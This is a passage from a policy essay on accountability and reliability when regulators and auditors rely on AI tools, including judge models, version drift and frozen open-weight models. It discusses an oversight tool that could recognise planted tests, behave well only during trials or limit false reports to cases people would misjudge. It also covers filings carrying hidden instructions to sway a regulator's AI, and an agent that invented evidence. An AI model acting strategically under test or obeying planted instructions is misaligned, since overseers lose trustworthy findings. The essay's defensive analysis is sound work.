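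Before using the cases, the overseer could show another language model pairs of planted and real transcripts and ask it to pick out the planted ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the cases need more work. A result near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, is encouraging but not conclusive, since the oversight tool may be better than this model at spotting the difference.

The overseer can avoid the recognition problem by checking ordinary files, which contain nothing artificial for the tool to recognise, as long as staff choose them at random after the tool has reported. But when cheating is rare, staff must read many files to find it, and a strategic tool could limit its false reports to cases that people would probably misjudge.

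The overseer should keep planting cases for as long as it uses the tool, because a tool that behaved well only during a trial period would pass any test confined to that period. Contag and colleagues also found test-cheating software in a Fiat. It used a timer rather than recognising a speed profile, and kept emissions low for about as long as an official test usually lasts.

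## Who answers for a wrong finding

A German court could convict Volkswagen managers because people had decided to put the cheating software into the cars. But an AI tool can lead a regulator to a wrong finding without anyone intending it. Regulated industries have long faced a milder form of this problem, since a loss estimate can also be badly wrong by accident. They usually have a named person vouch for the result and let an authority punish that person for careless work.

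### Actuaries, senior managers and audit partners

| | What the person vouches for | Who can discipline them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointed actuary at a US insurer | The insurer's reserves, the money it has set aside for unpaid claims, are reasonable | Actuaries' professional bodies |
| Senior manager for model risk at a British bank | The bank controls its models properly | The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm |
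| Partner in charge of a US company's audit | The accounts, including estimates that come from models, are fair in all material respects | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and the SEC |

None of the three is promising that a number is right. State laws such as Minnesota Statutes' *Actuarial Opinion of Reserves and Supporting Documentation* require the actuary's opinion every year. In the wording in NAIC's *Blanks Agenda Item Submission Form* (2025), the actuary states that the reserves meet the state's law, follow accepted actuarial standards and make "a reasonable provision" for unpaid claims. If claims later turn out higher than the reserves, the actuary is at fault only if the work was poor.

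Appointed actuaries also have some protection that Boeing's delegates lacked. An insurer that replaces its actuary must tell the state regulator within five business days, according to NAIC's *Regulatory Guidance on Property and Casualty Statutory Statements of Actuarial Opinion* (2026). The insurer must then report whether it and the actuary disagreed in the previous 24 months, and the former actuary must confirm or dispute that account in a letter.

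Actuaries are rarely disciplined. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline investigates complaints against them, but it can only recommend a penalty to the professional bodies. Its *Annual Summary 2025* (2026) lists two such recommendations in 2025 and 61 since 1992, about one for every twelve complaints the board has closed. These figures cover all US actuaries, not just appointed ones. The penalties can still be serious. In August 2026 the profession suspended a member for a year over a valuation of retirees' medical and life insurance, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Notice of Public Discipline* (2026).

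In its 2023 policy on model risk (SS1/23), Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) tells banks that use their own risk models to calculate capital requirements to make one senior manager responsible for the whole system of model risk control. That person doesn't sign for individual models, but must make sure that the bank validates them, has enough qualified staff and fixes problems promptly. The PRA can fine senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps, though it doesn't seem to have published a case over model risk.

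The closest case is probably that of Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB. The PRA fined him £81,620 in April 2023 over a botched move to a new computer system, which left many customers unable to use their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready, and the PRA found that he should have checked that assurance more thoroughly. A manager who buys an AI tool relying on the vendor's test results would be in much the same position.

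Auditors face enforcement more often. In the United States the audit firm signs the opinion, but since 2017 it has also had to disclose the name of the partner in charge. The PCAOB finished 33 cases about audits in 2025, with penalties of $17.6 million, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. More than two thirds of the respondents were firms rather than individuals.

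These numbers also depend on who runs the enforcer. The PCAOB's total, including cases not about audits, fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 the next year, and it completed most of the 37 before its chair had to leave in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The SEC's accounting and auditing cases fell from 31 to 10, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC, PCAOB audit enforcement hits multiyear lows during leadership shakeups*. Better audits seem unlikely to explain such large drops in one year.

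Requiring a signature may do more good before anything goes wrong than after. Actuaries asked the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline for confidential guidance 114 times in 2025, while it had only 24 complaints in process. Some wanted to know what to do when managers pressed them to sign defective filings. Having to sign gives a person a reason to refuse, and actuaries can also ask the board for advice. Other questions were about using AI tools such as Microsoft's Copilot in calculations and about signing an opinion when other people had done most of the work. These may soon become the same question, if AI tools do most of the work behind an opinion that an actuary signs.

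### The vendor, the agency and the official

The actuary, the senior manager and the audit partner all work for the supervised company or take its fees. None of these rules requires a comparable person at the regulator, where an oversight tool is used.

Suppose a state regulator's AI tool reads an insurer's files and wrongly reports that the insurer's reserves leave out a large group of claims. An official accepts the finding, the news gets out, and the insurer loses customers.

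The vendor will probably not pay for the damage. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 make customers responsible for checking outputs and generally cap the company's liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. In August 2025 OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 each for a year, so under the usual cap an agency could recover at most $1. Government contracts often replace parts of a vendor's standard terms, so the real limit may be higher, but the insurer in this example has no contract with the vendor.

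An AI tool may also have two vendors. If the original version of Elsa made a mistake, Anthropic and Deloitte could each blame the other's part of the tool. Neither had to provide anything like the expert certifications that Florida requires for a hurricane model.

A new European law on defective products covers software from 9 December 2026. It would not help the insurer either, because it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not companies for lost business.

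The agency and its official have their own legal protection. US law generally shields federal employees from personal lawsuits over negligence at work, and Britain's financial regulators are largely immune from damages unless they acted in bad faith. This makes sense because few people would agree to inspect a bank if one mistake could ruin them. But it often leaves a wronged company with little remedy beyond getting the finding overturned.

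From 2015, an Australian government programme known as Robodebt used automated calculations to claim debts, many of them false, from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. In 2024 the country's public service commissioner concluded that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times, but had no power to punish those who had already left. The software did simple arithmetic on people's incomes, so anyone could have understood the mistake, but the officials would have had a better excuse for missing it if the tool had been opaque.

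### "A human remains responsible"

Agencies usually respond to such worries by citing human review. Officials at every US financial regulator that was using AI at the end of 2024 told GAO that staff always considered AI outputs alongside other information. Resch writes in *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems* that the chair of Switzerland's financial regulator wants a "human in the loop" for all significant interventions.

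This covers the findings a tool makes, but not the ones it misses. If the SEC's software for spotting insider trading misses a suspicious trade, staff may never look at it, and then no human has made a decision to be responsible for.

The person responsible is also rarely named, as with the person who approved the OCC's framework. Resch cites a 2025 survey in which 37% of financial authorities had no formal governance or ethical framework for AI in supervision, and only 5% published reports on how AI affected their decisions. Resch wants authorities to define who is liable when a tool makes an error, but few seem to have done so.

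Actuaries have more specific rules, though these were written with people in mind. An appointed actuary who uses someone else's analysis for a material part of the reserves must name that person. From 2026, according to NAIC's draft guidance, the actuary's report must also give the amount of money involved, how far the actuary reviewed the analysis and what the review concluded. The same details would be very useful for analysis done by an AI tool. But the rules apply to work not produced under the actuary's direction, and an actuary who writes the prompts will probably regard the output as their own work.

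Actuarial guidance on AI fills part of this gap. The American Academy of Actuaries holds actuaries responsible for deciding whether and how to rely on AI tools, and asks them whether they have disclosed that reliance. There is no separate actuarial standard for AI, and the Academy's *Professionalism in the Age of AI* refers members to existing standards. These include one on modelling, which a former official of the profession summarises as requiring actuaries to have a basic understanding of the model. An actuary can learn what a language model is for and how often it errs, but not why it gave a particular answer.

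A bulletin from the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026) states the position most strongly: "AI does not reduce accountability; it concentrates it." This rule is clear and easy to enforce for professionals, but whether it is fair depends on how much the person who signs could have known.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias doubted that such a rule could always be fair. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he started from the principle that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually can, but neither may be able to do so when a machine learns from experience. Blaming either of them would then be unjust, and blaming the machine would make no sense. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which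 he considered unrealistic, or face cases in which nobody is responsible.

Language models only partly fit this description, because most don't keep learning while people use them. An agency can therefore test a fixed version before relying on it. By Matthias's argument, this would be harder with a machine that changes every day.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different injustice in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in highly automated systems the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. She cites Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing emergency. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automation had given them little practice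 at flying by hand in such conditions.

An examiner who approves an AI tool's finding could easily become a crumple zone, the person blamed if the finding is wrong. This doesn't contradict Matthias, because an organisation can put all the blame on one person even when nobody deserves all of it.

The best reply to Matthias is that nobody has to use the machine. Johannes Himmelreich made a version of this argument about autonomous weapons in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). A commander may be unable to predict what such a weapon will do, but still controls whether it causes harm by deciding whether to send it. Similarly, an employer who puts an untrained driver in a lorry is responsible for the resulting crash, even without foreseeing where it would happen. On this view, responsibility for a wrong finding could rest wholly with whoever chose to rely on the tool.

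Responsibility for a wrong finding might fall on the agency's leaders, who bought the tool, or on the examiner, who accepted its answer. Blaming the examiner is reasonable only if an attentive examiner would normally notice the error.

### How well people catch a tool's errors

Experiments suggest that they often don't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. The last column below combines the results in those proportions:

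| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so only the very experienced radiologists did better than they would have by copying every suggestion, and only slightly. Few overseers would keep a tool that was wrong so often, but people may well watch a tool less closely when it is nearly always right.

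Reviewing a written argument has similar problems. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), gave management consultants a business case designed so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, would reach a plausible but wrong conclusion. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those who used GPT-4 and about 60% of those who also received a short introduction to using it well. This task is closer to an examiner's work than reading scans is, although current language models would probably make fewer mistakes on it.

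*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, but they tended to gain where the people were better than the AI to begin with. An experienced bank examiner may therefore add a lot when checking a summary of a familiar rule, but probably adds much less when the tool reports a pattern across 1,000 transcripts.

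Accountability can also reduce errors from automation bias. In a flight simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions (*Accountability and automation bias*, 2000). This supports having an official sign each finding, as long as the official answers for its accuracy, has time to check it, and doesn't also have to answer for speed by meeting a quota of files.

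In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies let agencies and vendors avoid blame for bad tools. He wants agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they depend on it.

That seems right, and it means the reply to Matthias largely holds. Nobody can foresee a tool's next mistake, but the people who approve a tool can find out how often it errs and how often staff notice. If it produces 40 wrong findings a year and staff catch half, the other 20 will go out under someone's signature. A manager who approved the tool knowing those numbers has accepted those 20 errors. An examiner who checked and signed one of those findings is much less responsible if most colleagues would also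 have missed the error.

Some of the gap remains because the manager might do everything reasonable and still be wrong. A tool that behaves differently when it detects a test would give the manager a misleading error rate. The error rate might also be misleading if the supplier changed the language model without notice, though the manager could then blame the supplier.

### The AI auditors of 2026

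Overseers of AI companies have fewer professional rules than actuaries or accountants do. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

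In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor hired on 31 December could have no findings to report to a board committee that meets a month later.

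The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord sets no qualifications, doesn't define independence and has no rules on conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its safety controls, then agree to a narrow audit of them and report that they work. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. Moody's and S&P at least had to belong to an official category of rating agency.

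Two of the companies have gone further than the accord. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is generous, because examiners have a legal right of access, while these evaluators have access only because the companies agreed to it.

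Some professional standards exist. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify other organisations' management of AI. According to Desai, the main American accountants' body and a company called AIUC have combined an established examination of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Both are useful, but neither makes an individual evaluator answerable in the way that an actuary is. An unlicensed AI evaluator who signs a dishonest report seems to risk only their reputation, while an accountant who does so can lose their licence.

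### The auditors' own AI tools

Most of these arrangements have no specific provisions for the language models that the auditors use. The accord's four layers concern the developers' controls, and the quarterly tests examine the client's agents. Desai wants auditors to disclose their methods and undergo independent quality review, which would cover their AI tools only indirectly.

Financial auditing is further ahead. The PCAOB has amended its standards for audits in which software analyses electronic records, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The amendments require auditors to consider whether the electronic information is reliable, and set out how to investigate items the software flags. They apply to audits of company accounts, so AI safety auditors don't have to follow them.

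Rules about who is responsible may not be enough on their own, even for accountants. In 2025 Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reviewed how the six largest firms approved their automated tools, some of which used AI. It found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality, even though a named partner signed for each audit.

METR voluntarily described the faults of its analysis agents in detail in August. But an auditor hired under the accord could use the developer's own language model to read the developer's logs, then sign a favourable report that doesn't mention the model.

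## What the cases share and which remedies carry over

Clear responsibility is one of the five properties that older regulatory models supposedly had and AI tools lack. The table below applies all five to the nine cases. A model counts as separate if it has a different owner from the system it assesses and does not make the same mistakes as that system or other assessors.

| Case | Fixed | Inspectable | Accountable | Separate | Passive |
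| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banks' risk models | Mostly | Yes, slowly | Partly | No, banks rated their own loans | Yes |
| Credit rating models | Software yes, ratings no | Software yes, adjustments no | Weakly | No, agencies shared methods | Yes |
| Boeing's safety assessment | No, the software outgrew it | On paper | Signed, but no convictions | No, Boeing judged its own design | Yes |
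| Florida's hurricane models | Yes, by numbered version | Yes | Yes, experts sign | Mostly, apart from a shared storm record | Yes |
| Models under the 2011 US guidance | Changes needed validation | Except some bought-in ones | In principle | Partly | Yes |
| The FDA's Elsa | No | No | Unclear | Unknown | No sign of strategy |
| Judge models | Not quite, even at a fixed version | Weights at most | Up to the tester | No, errors overlap | Biased, strategy unproven |
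| METR's analysis agents | Results varied with the question | No | Yes, named investigators | No, same model as some attackers | Uncertain |
| Volkswagen's software | Yes, between updates | Yes, once outsiders looked | Yes, after ten years | Does not apply | No, engineers wrote the strategy |

The older models did worse than the five claims suggest. Only Florida's hurricane models come close to having every property, although they are private software containing trade secrets. Florida's commission refused to accept a model until its developer had opened it to inspectors and until experts had signed off on a numbered version. So whether a model stayed fixed and could be inspected depended at least as much on what officials demanded as on the technology.

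Separation was rare among both old and new tools. People who know enough to build a model usually have a stake in the result or have learned from the same data as everyone else.

The older regulatory models and the AI tools differ only in the last column, where the AI entries reflect doubt rather than proof. Volkswagen's strategic software belongs to neither group.

### Limiting what the tool can decide

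The output floor works only because supervisors can compare a bank's own figure with a second calculation that the bank can't influence. The Basel Committee's disclosure rules require banks that use their own models to publish both totals every quarter and explain the main differences.

No standard formula determines whether an AI agent cheated, but an overseer can create a crude substitute. Suppose half of all cheating involves opening a file outside the agent's own folder, and a simple text search finds every transcript in which that happened. If staff must read all of those transcripts, at least half of the cheating will reach them even if the AI tool fails completely. They will also have to read many false alarms.

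An even simpler limit is to let the tool add files to the reading pile but never remove files or close cases. This limit carries over easily because people can apply it without understanding how the tool works.

### Running every tool on the same cases

Supervisors can compare banks' models by giving every bank the same hypothetical portfolio, as the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2015) did for derivatives. The European Banking Authority (EBA) compares models across the EU every year. In June, the EBA (2026) reported that its latest exercise on internal market-risk models covered 43 banks, whose value-at-risk figures still differed little by historical standards.

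Models can give similar answers and still be wrong. According to the EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), banks' default estimates for several types of loan moved closer together between 2015 and 2024. But default rates on most consumer and other retail loans have risen since 2022, and in some cases the estimates have risen less. Comparing banks' estimates only with each other would not have revealed this.

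AI tools suit this remedy better than banks' models did. An overseer can run every candidate tool on the same files without relying on the suppliers to do it, and software can generate many of the tests. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe a free program from the research organisation RAND that changes an answer's formatting, wording or length and checks whether the judge model's verdict changes when it shouldn't. The program also reverses the correct label to test whether the judge detects the change. They tested four leading judges on safety, persuasion, misuse and agents' behaviour, and none was consistently reliable.

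A clean result may only mean that the tests were too narrow. A tool's rank on one subject may not hold on another. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a wider gap between open and closed models in hacking than the four months that the research group Epoch AI measures for general ability. Results can also depend on which tests are chosen within a subject. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) had AI agents both invent and run the tests. Their system produced 3.7 times as many valid kinds of test as RAND's program and found faults in judges of professionalism and toxicity where RAND's program had found none.

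### Independent data and inspection visits

Independent data must come from a source that neither the tool nor its supplier controls. In the older cases, loan defaults and road tests provided such data. In addition to the default estimates that banks make for capital requirements, EU supervisors now collect the ones banks make for their accounts. According to the EBA, the typical bank's accounting estimate for mortgages at the end of 2024 was only 63% of its capital estimate, perhaps because the capital rules require safety margins. This is somewhat reassuring after the German study, although the two estimates follow different rules.

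An overseer of AI has fewer such sources. A server's log can show which command a computer ran, even if the agent's transcript shows something different, but the company under investigation usually keeps the log. No log records whether an agent meant to deceive anyone. The overseer has to pay people to produce data on questions like that, so this remedy carries over at a much higher cost.

On-site inspection needs a right of entry and experts who can understand what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies, one of which corresponds to the "reasonable assurance" of a financial audit. It also discusses access to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Evaluators can use them to study how the model's abilities and behaviour developed.

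Inspectors at an AI company could read training documents and question staff. They might discover that the company had trained its model to judge the company's products leniently, which tests could miss. But the company's engineers usually can't explain a judge model's scores, so inspectors can learn much more about the company's conduct than about the model's reasoning.

### Approving a version that the supplier controls

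Florida can approve a numbered version because the developer must report any difference from it. Suppliers of hosted language models have no similar duty. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) studied how this affects audits. Facchini had language models decide whether to invest in startups, and how much, varying only the founders' gender, origin and university. The test was repeated over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in all.

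Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. In the first round, it gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others. A year later, under the same exact version name, the difference was about €13,000. The result had hardly changed after another five weeks, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though each model had too few repeat runs to rule it out. The newer models also favoured elite universities, but by different amounts. With DeepSeek's model, the advantage had largely shifted from the size of the investment to the decision to invest.

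Facchini also read the suppliers' policies and contracts. The stated notice periods ranged from zero to six months, and no contract guaranteed a stable model. In October, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the change was not visible in the answers. An overseer that had approved the older version could have started using an untested one without changing any settings.

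Asking the supplier's server which version answered doesn't solve this. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) collected 69,600 of the codes that OpenAI's servers used to identify their configuration. Over two months, each exact, dated version returned between 37 and 163 different codes. Many of these may reflect hardware or software changes that hardly affect the answers, but a customer can't tell which ones matter.

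The supplier could run the model in a protected part of the computer that signs each answer along with a record of the exact weights and settings. Ristea and Mavroudis think this could work, but the supplier would have to cooperate, and the industry doesn't yet have the necessary equipment at commercial scale. Until it does, version approval carries over properly only if the overseer holds the model's files.

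### Using several suppliers

A second supplier's tool helps catch errors only if its own errors differ from those of the first. The overseer therefore has to measure how much the two tools' errors overlap, rather than just pick another model family.

A second supplier also lets the overseer keep working if the first withdraws its model, even if the two suppliers' models don't make independent errors. This is probably the easiest way to justify the cost, since agencies have already lost access to a model within hours.

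### Keeping a frozen open-weight model

Several of these problems come from renting a language model. A regulator could instead keep an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier could update or retire it. It could also publish a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. A court's expert could then confirm that a rerun used the same model.

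The gap between open-weight and closed models is now fairly small, though it is still the usual objection to using open-weight ones. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters if a US agency doesn't want to rely on a Chinese model. Companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

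A delay of three to six months hardly matters for comparing bond prospectuses with capital rules. Freezing the model matters more, because it then falls further behind. If a regulator starts with a model that is three months behind, validates it for six months and uses it for two years, the model will end up nearly three years behind. That could be a serious weakness when the tool has to interpret transcripts from the newest agents. A regulator could reduce the problem by using a current hosted model to look for leads and requiring people or the frozen model to confirm each lead before it becomes a finding.

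Researchers who hold a model's files can also examine its internal activity. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, examined 64 open-weight judge models. On a benchmark where the better-looking answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people 45.6% of the time. A probe trained on the same judges' internal activity agreed 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of surface features such as length. The judges' internal activity often contained information that their verdicts didn't use.

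A regulator could therefore send a file to staff whenever the probe and the verdict disagree. But training the probe requires cases with known answers, and the improvement did not appear everywhere. The probe also produces just another score, which doesn't explain why the judge preferred one answer.

Explanations in words have a different weakness. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) describes software that summarises an AI judge's behaviour as a short set of rules. The rules closely matched the judge's behaviour on a test of detecting harmful content, but people struggled to understand them. Researchers can't yet give a company an itemised explanation of a particular verdict.

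The weights also reveal little about the model's training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A regulator using one of these models could not check whether its test cases were in that data. A public consortium in Switzerland has released a model with its weights, data and training code, so public bodies can produce a fully open model, though it may not be good enough for difficult oversight work.

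There seems to be no public example of a regulator that bases official findings on a frozen open-weight model and reruns it when someone objects. So the claim that AI tools can't be held fixed mostly describes how agencies buy them. Freezing does less to answer the claim about shared mistakes, because a frozen model still makes many of the same errors as other language models. It also wouldn't stop a tool from behaving strategically, but the regulator could repeat tests for strategic behavior without the supplier knowing.

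### What AI tools do better

Supervisors rarely had a bank's risk model on their own computers, so they depended on the bank to run tests. An overseer can test an AI tool without going through the company under review. At ten cents per request, 10,000 tests cost $1,000, although long transcripts would cost more. If the correct answers are known, 10,000 tests can measure a 1% error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, whereas 100 tests would probably find one error or none.

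The overseer can also change one detail and leave everything else the same, as Facchini did with the founders. A regulator could replace a famous bank's name with an unknown one in 1,000 files and count how many findings change.

An overseer can use one AI tool to apply the same question to every company, whereas each bank built its own risk models. The tool can read every file instead of a sample. It can also come from someone other than the company under review, which removes the conflict of interest behind most of the older failures. The overseer loses this last advantage when it uses an AI developer's own model to examine that developer.

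### Faster failures and new ones

Many failures of AI tools are old ones with fewer obstacles in their way:

| Old failure | What used to slow it down | With an AI tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model changes after approval | Someone had to write new code or ask permission | A supplier can change it for every user overnight |
| Assessors share a mistake | Each firm built its own model | Many agencies can rent the same one |
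| Companies design around a published model | Bankers adjusted one deal at a time | Software can try thousands of wordings |
| Staff use a model for the wrong purpose | A new use needed data and a budget | A new use needs one sentence |

The remedies for these failures can stay much the same, but they have to work faster. An annual review is little use for catching an overnight change, so the overseer needs to run a standard set of test files every day and before any important finding.

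Other failures, such as invented evidence, have no real counterpart in the older cases. METR's analysis agent, for example, described differences that did not exist. Staff can catch some invented evidence by requiring an exact quotation for every claim and using simple software to check that each quotation exists.

An excuse in the text a language model is assessing can also sway its assessment. A company could exploit this by writing its filings to persuade the regulator's tool, or by hiding instructions to the tool in a document. The overseer could run the tool twice, once with the company's explanations removed, and have staff read the files where the results differ. This works for questions about what an agent did, but less well for questions about motive, because removing the agent's explanations also removes much of the evidence.
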